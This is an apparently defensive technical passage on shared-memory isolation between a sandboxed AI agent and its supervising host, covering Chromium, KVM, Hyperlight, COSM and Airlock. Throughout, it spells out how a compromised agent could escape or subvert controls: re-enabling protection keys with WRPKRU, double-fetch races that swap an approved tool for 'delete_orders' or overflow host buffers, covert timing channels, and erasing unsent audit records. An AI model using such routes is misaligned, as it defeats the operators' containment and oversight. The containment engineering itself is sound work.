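A writable region has exactly one owner. The owner can transfer it to another process or, as described in Chromium's *writable_shared_memory_region.h*, convert it to read-only access. The conversion prevents new writable mappings only because the region can't be duplicated. If two processes held the region and one converted its own copy, the other could still create writable mappings. Mappings that already exist remain after the conversion. If a host lets an agent fill a writable region, then takes it back and makes it read-only, the host can't assume that the contents are fixed, because the agent may have kept its mapping.

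Any process with a handle to a Chromium *unsafe shared memory region* can write to it, and the type has a comment warning developers to use it with caution. The agent's result slots could be an unsafe region. Alternatively, the agent could create a read-only region and send it to the host, which could then map it only for reading. This would catch accidental writes by the host, as in the 14-page layout, but the agent would keep its writable mapping. "Read-only" describes only the receiver's access, so the host could not assume that the data would stay the same.

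The types also rely on the operating system to enforce them. Android's older shared memory, ashmem, ignored a file descriptor's access mode when creating a mapping, and all of its file descriptors were read-write. A Chromium process could send a region that its code called read-only, and the receiver could still map it as writable. The developers fixed this by removing write permission from the region itself.

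In Mozilla's *Bug 1479960*, a Firefox developer compared the ways to remove write access on four kinds of system. Firefox's current code adds FreeBSD:

| System | How the host removes write access | What the restriction covers |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | duplicates the handle without the write right | the new handle |
| POSIX shared memory, as on macOS | opens the memory twice, once read-only, then deletes its name | the read-only file descriptor |
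| Android's ashmem | removes write permission from the region | every mapping created afterwards |
| Linux memory file | adds a seal | the whole file |
| FreeBSD | permanently limits the rights of a duplicated file descriptor | the new file descriptor |

A host that runs on several operating systems has to test each method separately, because restricting one handle leaves other handles writable, while restricting the file or region does not.

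### Section handles on Windows

Windows calls a shared-memory object a *section* or file-mapping object. A process refers to it through a handle that carries access rights. According to Microsoft's *file mapping security and access rights*, the right to read allows only read-only and copy-on-write views of the memory. In a copy-on-write view, a process's changes go to a private copy. A separate right allows writable views. The host can keep a handle with both rights and create a second one for the agent with only the right to read.

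This protects the section only if the agent can't regain the missing right. According to a comment in Mozilla's *SharedMemoryPlatform_windows.cpp*, if a section has no access list, any process can duplicate its handle with any rights. An empty access list, by contrast, grants no rights to anyone. Forshaw (2014) found that Chrome's read-only sharing failed on Windows because unnamed sections had no access control. Chromium and Firefox now put an empty access list on unnamed sections.

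In Chromium 139, *platform_shared_memory_region_win.cc* (2018) creates the section with an empty access list, then replaces the first handle with one that cannot change that list. To make the region read-only, it duplicates the handle again with only the rights to read the section and query its properties, and closes the writable handle.

The code also checks each handle it receives by trying to duplicate it with write access. If this succeeds for a supposedly read-only region, the code rejects the region. The older POSIX code similarly checked the access mode but ended the receiving process on a mismatch. Rejecting the region is better for a host, because an agent should not be able to crash the host by sending the wrong type of handle.

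### The Wayland proposal for read-only mapping in the server

In Wayland, the client draws an image in shared memory and the more privileged server reads it, just as a sandboxed agent writes a result for its host to read. The standard server library mapped the client's memory with write permission, even though displaying an image requires only reading it.

This choice made clients' protections fail. Dufresne's *Importing Read-Only FD from Pipewire to compositor fails* describes an attempt to pass images from PipeWire, a media server, to a Wayland server. PipeWire can send the same camera images to several programs, and it shares them through read-only file descriptors because copying them for each one would take too many resources. The Wayland server requested a writable mapping and got an error. GStreamer, a multimedia framework, had the same problem with the future-write seal. According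 to GStreamer's *allocators*, its developers added the seal to its image buffers, then removed it because it broke the display of images through Wayland.

The proposal *Map shared memory from the client read-only* would have the server request only read permission, because clients may want to share memory that the server has no right to write, and because write access invites mistakes in the server's own code. The second reason also applies to the host, which should map the agent's nine pages read-only. Designers of a new sandbox can do this from the start, before other programs depend on a writable mapping.

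Mapping the memory read-only in the server doesn't stop the client from changing an image while the server displays it. This can be acceptable for pixels. In a Linux kernel discussion on The Mail Archive, one developer argued that a graphics client is free to write garbage into its buffer, because the server will simply display it. A host that only displays an agent's screen can also show the image directly from shared memory, which avoids copying 8.3 megabytes per image, as long as no pixel value affects an address, a length or a decision. If the host compresses the image or searches it for a password, pixels that change during that work may cause a double fetch, so the host should copy or freeze the image first.

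### Memory protection keys inside one process

Some hosts run an agent's code inside their own process, for example as a plug-in. Host and agent then share a page table, so ordinary page permissions apply equally to both. *Memory protection keys*, a feature of many recent Intel and AMD processors, add permissions that can differ between threads and change quickly.

Each page-table entry holds a key from 0 to 15. A 32-bit register called PKRU has two bits for each key. One disables all access to pages with that key, and the other disables only writes. Suppose the host assigns key 1 to the task pages. Key 1 uses bits 2 and 3 of the register, and bit 3 disables writes, so the host sets the register to 8 before it calls the agent's code. A write to the task pages then causes a fault, even if the page table allows writing.

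The WRPKRU instruction changes the register. It is unprivileged, so any program can execute it without involving the kernel. This makes switching fast, but the agent can also execute it with the value 0 and regain access to every page that its page table allows. Protection keys therefore isolate only code whose instructions somebody has vetted.

ERIM and Hodor, two research systems from 2019, do this vetting. ERIM searches a program's executable memory for the bytes that encode WRPKRU. It permits the instruction only where the code that follows either enters the trusted part of the program or checks that the restrictions are back in force. It must also find and rewrite code where the bytes occur by accident, such as across the boundary between two other instructions. Hodor confines permission changes to fixed entry points for protected libraries and uses the processor's hardware breakpoints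 to catch stray copies of the instruction. A complete check must also cover XRSTOR, which can load a saved value into PKRU.

An AI agent makes vetting harder because it keeps producing new code. Each new executable page must be inspected before it runs, and no thread can be allowed to modify it afterwards. Restricting the agent to Python helps only if the interpreter and its modules provide no way to run machine code, but the standard `ctypes` module does provide one. Vetting must also cover system calls, because a Linux process can write to its own memory through the file `/proc/self/mem`, and the kernel does not apply protection keys to those writes. WebAssembly runtimes avoid some of these difficulties by generating the machine code themselves.

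An agent that can execute any instruction should run in at least a separate process. Protection keys can still guard against mistakes in the host's own process. For example, the host could disable its writes to the task pages and enable them only inside the function that adds an answer.

### Dependence on the shared kernel

The kernel keeps seals, access modes, handle rights and page tables in its own memory, so none of them can stop an agent that has taken over the kernel. Forshaw calls kernel security extremely important to sandboxes such as Chrome's. He points to tools like seccomp, a Linux filter on system calls, that reduce how much kernel code a sandboxed process can reach.

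Shared memory works well with such a filter. Once the host has set up the two memory files, the agent can read the task and write results without system calls, except perhaps one to signal that a message is ready. But the compilers, shells and package managers that a coding agent runs use many system calls, so its filter has to leave much of the kernel exposed.

The kernel's code for handling seals can also have bugs. Until Linux 6.7, one bug made the kernel refuse safe mappings, which inconvenienced developers but did not let anyone write. A bug that allowed an unsafe mapping would defeat the seal without any visible error in the host.

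## Blocking writes between virtual machines

Kernel flaws have let programs alter cached copies of files they only had permission to read, so the layer that blocks an agent's writes should be outside the agent's kernel. If the agent runs in a virtual machine (a *guest*), that layer is the second-stage page table.

### What happens on a forbidden write

Suppose the task is again in physical page 0x81234, and the guest's kernel knows that page as guest-physical page 0x100000. The agent has taken over the kernel and set the write bit in the guest's page table:

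| Table | Who controls it | From | To | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's page table | agent | virtual page 0x40000 | guest-physical page 0x100000 | yes |
| Second-stage page table | hypervisor | guest-physical page 0x100000 | physical page 0x81234 | no |

When the agent tries to write a byte at address 0x40000123, the processor checks both tables. The first allows the write and gives the guest-physical address 0x100000123, but the second forbids it, so the processor stops the guest and passes control to the hypervisor before the byte changes. The agent can point other virtual pages at the same guest-physical page, or replace its page table, but every access to that page still goes through the hypervisor's entry for page 0x100000.

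KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, lets a host process make part of a guest's memory read-only. The process supplies memory in *slots*, each of which links a range of guest-physical addresses to a range of the process's own memory. It creates a slot with the call `KVM_SET_USER_MEMORY_REGION`, and can add the flag `KVM_MEM_READONLY` if KVM reports that it supports read-only slots on that machine. The 14-page layout needs two slots:

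| Pages | Guest-physical addresses | Size in bytes | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4, written by the host | 0x100000000–0x100004FFF | 20,480 | `KVM_MEM_READONLY` |
| 5–13, written by the agent | 0x100005000–0x10000DFFF | 36,864 | none |

The flag restricts only the guest, so the host process can still write to pages 0 to 4.

When the guest writes to a read-only slot, KVM returns control to the host process with the exit reason `KVM_EXIT_MMIO`, which it also uses for accesses to emulated devices. The exit record contains the guest-physical address, the length and the bytes the guest tried to store. If the host process ignores the record and resumes the guest, the guest continues with its next instruction and gets no error, whereas a Linux process that writes to a read-only page normally gets a signal. The guest has to read the page back to find out that its write had no effect.

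No correct program writes to the task pages in the order-total example, so the host can log the first attempt and end the run. The host needs some limit on forbidden writes in any case, because an agent can keep the host process busy by repeating them in a loop. The code that handles these exits must also not complete the write through the host's own mapping, which could happen if it treated the address as an emulated device.

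Mistakes in the host process can still let the agent write to the pages. KVM allows two slots to use the same host memory at different guest-physical addresses, so a writable slot left over from testing would let the agent change the task. The second-stage table also restricts only accesses by the guest's processors. When a virtual disk serves a read request, the host's device code copies the data into guest memory through the host's writable mapping. An agent could request a disk read into a task page, so the device code must reject any destination in a read-only slot. A physical device under the guest's direct control accesses memory through a separate table, the IOMMU's, which needs the same restriction.

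The host can also use the second-stage table to freeze a result, so that the guest can't change it while the host reads it. KVM fixes the read-only flag when it creates a slot, so the host has to pause the guest's processors, delete the slot and create a read-only one in its place. To freeze a single page in the middle of a slot, the host also has to split the slot. For a small message, making a private copy is simpler and almost certainly faster.

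Some writes are supposed to reach the hypervisor. The agent can signal that a message is ready by writing to an address with no memory behind it, so the shared region needs no field for this signal. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation*, a host can register such an address so that a write to it makes KVM signal an event instead of triggering an exit. The host can also have KVM signal the event only when the agent writes a specific value.

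### Hyperlight's base image and scratch memory

Hyperlight divides a guest's memory into a *snapshot*, a base image that holds the program and its starting data, and a *scratch* region, which holds what changes during a run. In the usual build of version 0.15.0, the guest's mapping of the snapshot is read-only, while the guest can read, write and execute the scratch region. The build option `unshared_snapshot_mem` makes the snapshot writable and executable too, so an operator who relies on a read-only snapshot should check whether the library was built with this option.

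Besides improving security, a read-only image lets several sandboxes share one physical copy, because none of them can change what the others read. It also lets the host reset a sandbox by clearing its scratch memory, without reloading the program.

But programs expect to change their variables, and many of these start out in the base image. The guest handles this with copy-on-write:

1. The guest's own page table maps the variable's page to the base image and marks it read-only.
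2. The program writes to the variable, and the processor raises an ordinary page fault inside the guest.
3. The guest's fault handler takes a free page of scratch memory and copies the 4,096 bytes into it.
4. The handler changes the guest's page table so that the same virtual page leads to the copy, with write permission.
5. The program repeats the write, which now succeeds.

The guest needs page tables that it can change, so these must also be in scratch memory. The hypervisor takes no part in the copying, which avoids a switch out of the guest for every page.

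An agent that has taken over the guest can skip the copying and mark a page of the base image as writable in the guest's own page table, but the second-stage table still blocks the write. The guest's handler is therefore needed only to keep ordinary programs working, and a broken or hostile handler can't damage the image.

This arrangement protects the program the host loaded, but not the messages the host sends later. Hyperlight's buffers for function calls and results are in the scratch region, where the guest can change everything, including the host's input. The host should keep its own record of what it sent rather than read a message back from the buffers.

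Hyperlight's library restricts its own host code too. While the host code prepares a sandbox or takes a snapshot, it has exclusive use of the memory and can write anywhere in it. Before the guest runs, the library splits this access into a guest view and a narrower host view, and a lock prevents the host from regaining exclusive use while the guest runs.

### Keeping both views on the same physical pages

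A permission on a shared page is useful only if the host and the guest use the same physical page. This is rarely a problem under KVM, which follows changes that Linux makes to the host process's memory. Hyperlight can also run on MSHV, Microsoft's hypervisor for Linux, which does not follow these changes. When Hyperlight gives memory to an MSHV guest, a kernel module pins the physical pages then backing the host's addresses and maps them into the guest. The guest keeps those pages until the host unmaps or remaps the region, even if Linux has since backed the host's addresses with different pages.

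Clearing memory between runs can leave the host and an MSHV guest using different pages. A process can clear memory quickly by asking Linux to discard its pages, because Linux supplies new pages full of zeros when the process next touches those addresses. Suppose the host discards the page at 0x81234 and receives the one at 0x9ABCD in its place. The host would then read zeros, but an MSHV guest would still use 0x81234, which holds the last run's data, and the host would never see what the guest wrote next. Hyperlight therefore discards pages only in builds that support only KVM. In builds that support MSHV, it overwrites the existing pages with zeros, which takes longer but keeps the host and guest on the same memory.

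This kind of mistake can break confidentiality as well as integrity. The host would have checked that the region was empty, but the empty page it found would have been the wrong one.

### Secure IVSHMEM and enforcement inside the guest

The supervising software can also run in its own virtual machine, next to the agent's. QEMU's ivshmem device connects two guests by giving both access to the same memory through an emulated PCI card. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure IVSHMEM* that existing implementations have no access control, so any program in a connected guest that can open the device can read or change another program's data. Their example is a car in which a real-time system shares memory with an Android entertainment system.

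Secure IVSHMEM divides the memory into a control section, which only the trusted host may change, and separate channels for each pair of communicating services. Two services get a channel through a handshake in which the hypervisor acts as a certificate authority:

1. The client sends its identity, a random number and a timestamp, which make an old message useless if an attacker replays it.
2. The host answers with its certificate and opens a temporary channel.
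3. The client sends its own certificate, signs the random number and names the service it wants to reach.
4. The host verifies this and forwards the request to the server.
5. The server replies with its certificate, a signature and its decision.
6. The host verifies the server, creates the permanent channel and deletes the temporary ones.
7. The client and server exchange data directly.

An optional eighth step would let them resume a session without repeating the handshake.

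A Linux kernel module in each guest enforces the access permissions. It intercepts attempts to map, read or write the device, looks up which processes may use the channel, and returns a permission error to any other process. Once a process has mapped its channel, it reads and writes the memory directly, so the module adds little delay to each access.

Kim and colleagues tested this on two Linux guests under QEMU. The handshake took 150 microseconds, and the round-trip time for a 32-bit number rose from 8.1 to 8.4 microseconds. Throughput fell by as much as 20 to 25% for messages of up to 256 bytes, but stayed within 5% of the unprotected version for messages of at least 1 kilobyte. Throughput fell more when many channels were in use. With eight, each carried about 1.23 gigabytes per second instead of 1.56, a loss of 21%.

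In further tests, the module blocked all 30 attempts at each of three attacks: mapping memory outside a channel, reading the control section, and impersonating a service.

These results don't carry over to an agent that controls its kernel. The design assumes that every guest loads the module and keeps it running, but it also allows for an attacker who may have administrator rights in one guest. A Linux administrator can normally remove a kernel module, or load another one that maps the card's memory directly. The second-stage table would not stop this, because it gives each guest access to the whole region. All 90 attempts took place with the module active, so they tested its rules but not whether an attacker could turn it off.

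A designer could keep the handshake but move enforcement to the hypervisor, which would create a separate memory object for each pair of guests and map it into only those two. The agent's kernel then could not reach channels between other guests. The handshake would still establish which service was at the other end, and the module could still isolate ordinary programs within a guest from one another.

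### COSM's permission matrix

The memory device itself can also enforce permissions. The Compute Express Link (CXL) standard lets several computers use one external memory device, and any computer set up to share a region can normally both read and write it. *Extended Description of Controlled Shared Memory (COSM) Isolation* (Sundaravarathan, Reisslein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device whose memory controller checks each access against a table of permissions.

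For each region *m* and computer *n*, the table has two bits that can change over time. *W*ₘ,ₙ(*t*) is 1 if the computer may write to the region at time *t*, and *R*ₘ,ₙ(*t*) is 1 if it may read it. With *N* computers, the bits for one region form a matrix with two rows and *N* columns. Treating the host and agent as two computers gives these settings:

| Use of the region | Host writes | Agent writes | Host reads | Agent reads |
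|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSM's one-way channel from host to agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pages 0–4 of the 14-page layout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pages 5–13 of the 14-page layout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrestricted sharing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disconnected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

COSM's one-way channel is stricter than the 14-page layout because it also prevents the sender from reading the region. Page tables on Intel and AMD processors can't enforce this, since they don't allow writing without reading. The restriction rarely matters for a single agent, which already knows what it wrote. It matters more if several senders use a region and should not see one another's data.

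Because the bits can change during operation, the device can let one computer write, then withdraw the permission before another reads. This freezes the result without requiring either operating system to cooperate. COSM's second level of protection inspects the data itself, for example to check that a field is within a given range. That check would run in the device, but somebody still has to define the correct range for each field.

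Sundaravarathan and colleagues built the device on a reconfigurable chip and measured how permission settings and load affected read and write speeds and delays. Their testbed connected separate computers, but they suggest that COSM could also isolate virtual machines or containers within one computer. The device would then need a way to tell the guests apart, since all their accesses would arrive from the same machine.

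An attacker who takes over a computer's operating system and hypervisor still can't get past the memory controller, which is its advantage over a hypervisor. The device's own management software sets the bits, so that software needs to be protected instead. An operator who runs agents on ordinary servers can provide the same read-only access with a second-stage page table, which requires no special hardware.

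### Airlock's two virtual machines

Airlock combines the two-guest arrangement with enforcement that neither guest controls. Abdollahi and colleagues put the agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The hardware protects the memory and processor state of a *confidential virtual machine* from the underlying operating system and hypervisor. The supervisor acts as the host here and checks the agent's requests against the user's rules.

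The separation addresses two weaknesses of simpler designs. If the supervisor runs on the underlying operating system, an agent that escapes its virtual machine may be able to take over the supervisor too. If the supervisor shares the agent's virtual machine, an agent that takes over that machine's kernel also controls the supervisor.

Airlock uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, in which firmware called the Realm Management Monitor controls the second-stage page tables. The underlying operating system still provides memory and decides when each virtual machine runs, but it cannot read the virtual machines' private memory or edit those tables.

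Airlock bases its sharing on two earlier systems. CAEC introduced memory that two confidential virtual machines can share directly, so they don't have to encrypt data and pass it through memory that the underlying system can read. MICA added policies on which virtual machines may communicate. These policies can also cover indirect paths, such as a second virtual machine that communicates with both the agent and the underlying system. Airlock adds direct signals between the two machines sharing memory, along with a virtual socket and a virtual file system.

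The firmware sets up the shared region as follows:

1. Each virtual machine receives a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its starting state. The agent's policy is part of its kernel's start-up command, which the hash of its own starting state covers, and the user supplies the supervisor's policy separately.
2. Both virtual machines send their policies to the firmware.
3. The firmware confirms that the policies agree on the two identities and the shared region, and that the hashes match its own measurements.
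4. It maps the region into those two virtual machines only. It also removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the underlying system and refuses to let it share more.
5. The drivers for the socket and file system start using the region.

Neither virtual machine can change its policy after the firmware accepts it. The policy is like a seal on a Linux memory file, except that it holds even if an attacker takes over either guest's kernel. The firmware also includes the policy in a signed statement, so an outside party can verify which software started and which memory it could share. The outside party cannot tell from the statement whether an attacker has since taken control of the software.

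The agent can reach files and networks only through the supervisor, which opens connections for the agent and checks each file request. The agent receives fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved destinations. An agent that dumped all its own memory would therefore find no usable password or key, unless a website had returned one in a response.

Abdollahi and colleagues don't claim to have closed every hidden path. The agent's machine still has to contact the underlying system to read the settings of its emulated devices. If that system were working with the agent, the agent could encode data in the values or timing of those accesses.

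### Exclusive sharing is not one-way sharing

The firmware restricts which machines can reach the region, but both machines with access can write to it. The region is 32 megabytes (8,192 pages) and contains a small area for each virtual device and a shared pool of buffers. The agent's driver writes the header of each device area, which gives the position, size and format of the device's queues, and the descriptors in those queues. The supervisor uses these fields to find the data.

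The supervisor has to treat all 8,192 pages as agent-written under the one-writer rule. A compromised driver could give 33,554,432 as a queue's starting offset, which is the first byte past the end of the region, and only a bounds check in the supervisor's code would prevent the supervisor from reading there. The agent can also change the supervisor's replies after they arrive. That mostly harms the agent, but the supervisor must never store anything in the region that it will need again, such as the approved version of a file.

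The trusted side of this channel is fairly large. Abdollahi and colleagues wrote 4,492 lines of code for the supervisor's machine to handle the shared queues and serve the two devices. By default, the supervisor's Linux kernel also processes the socket queues itself, because this was faster than an ordinary program. An exploitable bug in that code could give the agent control of the supervisor's kernel, and with it the rules and credentials. The design therefore assumes that hostile input is handled correctly.

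Some of this exposure looks avoidable. The supervisor could choose the queue positions itself and keep them in private memory, as in the 14-page layout. MICA's policies can also declare memory permissions, so it seems possible to put the supervisor's replies in a second region that the agent can read but not write. Airlock instead reuses the existing Linux drivers, which lets agents and their tools run unmodified.

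### An audit log outside the machine

The log has to survive even if an agent eventually takes over the supervisor. A program in the supervisor's virtual machine records file decisions, connections and the policies in force. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old record breaks the chain. At short intervals, the program sends a digest of the new records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. It also sends the records themselves, as far as they fit within the 8-kilobyte limit per entry.

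An attacker who takes over the supervisor can add false records afterwards but can't rewrite the ones already in the ledger. The attacker could still erase records that haven't reached it. For file accesses, that means the last few seconds of records, because the accesses go ahead without waiting and the program sends their records every two seconds by default. The supervisor opens a new HTTPS connection only after the ledger has confirmed the record of it. The program also writes a record every ten seconds when nothing happens, so an investigator can distinguish an idle agent from a log that has stopped working.

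Waiting added an average of 259 milliseconds per connection. Each test task opened an average of 14.6 such connections, mostly to the language model, so waiting added 3.8 seconds per task. Logging file accesses took 0.07 seconds per task.

The log is less detailed than a full trace. It has one summary record per open file for ordinary reads and writes, and it omits the agent's internal computations. It can show that the agent opened a file and then connected to a website, but not necessarily what the agent sent there.

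### What the separation costs

No commercial processor with Arm's confidential-computing feature was available when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests. They measured speed on a Radxa development board that emulates the feature in software, so the timings are estimates of speed on real hardware. They separately checked that the functions worked in the QEMU emulator.

| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
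|---|---|---|
| Median round trip for a signal | 38.5 microseconds | 9.9 microseconds |
| Socket round trip, 64 bytes | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| Socket round trip, 256 kilobytes | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Socket throughput | baseline | 51–70% lower |
| Direct file writes, 4 kilobytes | baseline | 13% lower throughput, 14% longer delay |
| Direct file writes, 1 megabyte | baseline | 10% lower throughput |
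| Direct file reads | baseline | 3–6% lower throughput |
| File reads from the agent's own cache | baseline | within 1% |
| 4-kilobyte writes, each saved to disk at once | baseline | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |

The baseline for signals is ivshmem, which passes each signal through the underlying system. Airlock's firmware delivers signals directly if both policies allow it. The baseline for sockets is two programs inside the same virtual machine, and the baseline for files is a virtual machine with direct access to its disk.

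Small messages are therefore no slower than before, which suits tool requests. Large transfers are slower, but even the lowest socket speed in the tests, 4.1 gigabits per second, would be enough to send 30 uncompressed screen images per second, which takes about 2 gigabits per second. Programs that save every small write to disk, as some databases do, would slow down the most.

Airlock increased the mean time for 12 complete agent tasks, each repeated six times, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds (7%) without the audit log and to 95.0 seconds with it. Most of the time was spent waiting for the language model, which Airlock doesn't affect. Local work alone took 33% longer. Part of that increase may be because the agent had two virtual processors under Airlock, while the comparison system had three for everything.

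If an operator trusts the underlying system, a KVM guest with a read-only memory slot prevents the agent from changing the host's data, and it works on current servers. Airlock is worth its extra complexity when the operator also needs to protect the supervisor from that system, or needs a log that survives a successful attack. It depends on changes to Arm's firmware and has not yet been ported to other processors. Abdollahi and colleagues think Intel could add the necessary functions to the firmware module that supports its confidential virtual machines, but they expect AMD's SEV-SNP to be harder to support.

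## Copying agent-written data before checking it

In the 14-page layout, the agent can change pages 5 to 13 even while the host is reading them, so the host has to read them in a way that is safe whatever the agent writes and whenever it writes.

### A length that changes after the check

Suppose the agent puts a 64-byte result in the first slot, on page 5, after the 8-byte length field. The host has a private buffer of 4,096 bytes and rejects any length above 4,088. Its code might be:

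```c
if (slot->length > 4088)
    return ERROR;
memcpy(buffer, slot->message, slot->length);
```

This looks correct, but it reads the length from shared memory twice, once for the check and once for the copy. The agent can change it in between:

| Time | Host | Agent | Length in the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | writes the result and its length | 64 |
| 2 | reads 64 and accepts it | | 64 |
| 3 | | changes the length | 60,000 |
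| 4 | reads 60,000 and starts copying that many bytes | | 60,000 |
| 5 | writes past the end of its buffer | | 60,000 |

The buffer is full after 4,096 bytes, with 55,904 left to copy. The host's mapping contains 36,856 bytes from the start of the message to the end of page 13, and the agent can write all of them. The agent therefore chooses the first 32,760 bytes written past the end of the buffer. If these bytes replace an address that the host later jumps to, the agent may be able to run code in the host. The copy will probably crash the host when it reaches the end of the mapping, but the agent can avoid that by setting the length to 36,856 instead of 60,000.

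*Identifying and Exploiting Windows Kernel Race Conditions via Memory Access Patterns* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2013) gives almost the same example, in which Windows kernel code checks a length against a 256-byte buffer and then reads the length again for the copy. In another of its examples, which has no length check, the kernel reads a size to allocate a buffer and reads the size again to fill it, so an attacker can supply a small number for the allocation and a large one for the copy.

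The agent has to make its change at the right moment, but it can usually keep trying, because a failed attempt rarely does damage. Jurczyk and Coldwind believe that a second processor core makes any such bug fully exploitable, since one core can keep changing the value while another runs the vulnerable code.

An attacker can also detect the first read instead of guessing when it happens. *Automated Detection, Exploitation, and Elimination of Double-Fetch Bugs using Modern CPU Features* (Schwarz, Gruss and colleagues, 2017) compared three attacks on a Linux bug in which the kernel read a value twice, about 2.5 microseconds apart. Switching the value back and forth as fast as possible succeeded in 25% of 1,000 attempts, an exploit tuned to that bug succeeded in 84%, and the paper's own method succeeded in 97%. That method repeatedly removes the value from the processor's cache and times the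 next read. A fast read means the kernel has just loaded the value, so the attacker changes it immediately. The method needs memory that both sides can access, which a shared region provides.

### Reading in a safe order

The host can prevent the overflow by reading the length only once:

1. Read the length into a private variable.
2. Reject the message if the variable is above 4,088.
3. Copy that many bytes of the message into a private buffer.
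4. Parse and check the private copy, and don't go back to the slot.

If the agent writes 60,000 after step 1, the host's variable still contains 64, and the host copies 64 bytes. The agent can also change the message during step 3, which may leave the host with part of one message and part of another. This is harmless because the agent could have sent the same mixture itself, and the host checks whatever it received.

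If slots have a fixed size, the host can also copy the whole 4,096-byte page and then read the length from the copy, so the agent can't affect how much the host copies. Copying the page takes about 0.4 microseconds, compared with a few nanoseconds for a 64-byte message, but the difference is negligible next to the time a tool call takes. The host still has to check the length before parsing the message.

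Copying before checking also matters for values other than lengths. Suppose the host compares the tool name in a slot with its list of permitted tools, then copies the request and runs the tool named in the copy. The agent can write `read_orders` in the slot before the comparison, then change it to `delete_orders` before the copy. The host then runs a tool it never approved, even though nothing overflows. Error handlers and logging code can cause similar problems if they receive a pointer to the slot instead of the copy.

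### When the compiler adds a second read

A compiler may turn source code that reads a value once into instructions that read it twice. The best-known case is in Xen, a hypervisor whose virtual device drivers have two parts. The frontend runs in the guest, and the backend runs by default in a privileged management virtual machine. They exchange requests through a ring buffer in shared memory.

In Insinuator's *Xen XSA 155* (2015), Felix Wilhelm describes a bug he found in the backend for PCI devices. A `switch` statement selects the code for each type of request, using a command number in shared memory. The source mentions the number once. The compiler, gcc, turned the statement into a jump table, which is a list of code addresses with one entry for each command:

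1. Read the command number from shared memory and compare it with 5, the highest valid number.
2. If it is higher, go to the code for unknown commands.
3. Read the command number from shared memory again and use it to select an entry in the table.
4. Jump to the address in that entry.

A guest that changes the number between the two reads can make the backend take an address from outside the table, and potentially run the guest's own code in the management machine. The window is only two instructions wide, but Wilhelm says an attacker can hit it in less than two minutes on a system with several cores. He thought the practical impact was probably low because the bug affected only guests with direct access to a PCI device, but added that cloud machines with GPUs were making such access more common.

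The compiler was allowed to do this because, for ordinary memory, it may assume that a value stays the same unless the program changes it or synchronizes with another thread. Under that assumption, reading the value again gives the same result as keeping it in a register. Schwarz and colleagues describe another form of the problem, in which the compiler turns a `switch` into a series of comparisons and reads the variable again for each one.

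A private variable in the source code is therefore not enough. If the host's code contains `n = slot->length`, the compiler may discard `n` and generate code that reads the slot wherever the source uses `n`. It may also remove an ordinary copy of the whole message, so later code reads the shared original.

Xen Project's *paravirtualized drivers incautious about shared memory contents* (2015; XSA-155, CVE-2015-8550) covers this bug and similar ones in Xen's disk, network and display backends. The advisory includes patches for Linux, NetBSD, QEMU and Xen itself, because changing settings would not help. Many of the patches use a new macro, `RING_COPY_REQUEST`, which copies a request out of the ring before the driver examines it.

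The advisory warns that a bug in some versions of gcc can make even this macro ineffective for structures that consist entirely of bitfields, which are fields sized in bits rather than bytes. Xen's own protocols have no such structures, but the advisory tells developers of other protocols to watch for them. A host's developers should inspect the compiled code of their copying function, and do so again when they change compilers.

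### Volatile reads and data races

C, C++ and Rust all let programmers mark a memory access as *volatile*, which tells the compiler that the value may change in ways it can't see. The compiler must then carry out each read in the source, without adding or removing any. In C, the host can read the length this way:

```c
uint64_t n = *(volatile uint64_t *)&slot->length;
```

After this line, `n` keeps one value however often the host uses it.

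A volatile read isn't necessarily *atomic* (indivisible). A 32-bit processor may need two instructions to read a 64-bit length, and if the agent changes the value between them, the host can get a mix of the old and new values. This is safe as long as the host uses the same number it checked. Volatile reads also don't control the order of the processor's other memory accesses. The host might see that a message is ready but still read old bytes from the slot, so it needs a separate ordering instruction.

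Volatile doesn't fully satisfy the language rules either. In C and C++, a *data race* occurs if two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes, at least one of the accesses isn't atomic, and nothing establishes which comes first. A program with a data race has undefined behavior, meaning the standard places no requirements on what the program does. Rust doesn't yet have its own memory model, and developers generally treat it as following the C and C++ rules.

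A comment in Hyperlight's source code explains that if a hostile guest writes to shared memory without synchronizing, the host's read of the same location becomes a data race, and the behavior of the entire host program becomes undefined. The same happens if the guest reads a location without synchronizing while the host is writing to it. Making the host's own accesses atomic doesn't solve the problem, because one non-atomic access by the guest is enough to cause a data race.

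The rules are less severe in LLVM, the compiler framework that Rust uses. A racing read there returns an undefined value, much like a read of uninitialized memory. But LLVM may treat an undefined value as a different number each time the program uses it, so the host could check one length and copy another, even though the processor read memory only once. LLVM's `freeze` instruction makes such a value stay the same each time it is used, and Hyperlight's developers would ideally apply it to everything they read from the sandbox.

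The standards don't yet support this use of volatile. According to the comment, a 2018 C++ proposal called volatile the right tool for memory shared with untrusted code and cited the Xen bug. The C++ committee adopted the proposal for C++20 and mostly reversed it for C++23, but neither change altered the definition of a data race. Another proposal would exempt volatile accesses from that definition, but it has stalled.

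Hyperlight's developers considered writing the reads in assembly language, where only the processor's rules apply, but they would have needed a version for each type of processor. They instead chose volatile reads, which the specification doesn't permit here, and hoped that no reasonable compiler would break them. This seems sensible, because Linux also relies on volatile for this purpose, and a compiler that broke the practice would break Linux too.

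### How Hyperlight and Fuchsia read shared memory

An earlier release of Hyperlight copied shared memory one byte at a time with volatile reads. Version 0.15.0 copies 16 bytes at a time, and uses single bytes only at the ends, where the data doesn't line up with a multiple of 16. The library takes a message from the guest in this order:

1. Read a pointer at the start of the buffer, and check that it lies inside the buffer.
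2. Use it to find and read a second pointer, which gives the position of the newest message, and check that too.
3. Read the 4-byte size at the start of the message, and check that the message fits in the available space.
4. Allocate a private buffer of the checked size and copy the message into it.
5. Decode the private copy.
6. Move the first pointer back and clear the message from shared memory.

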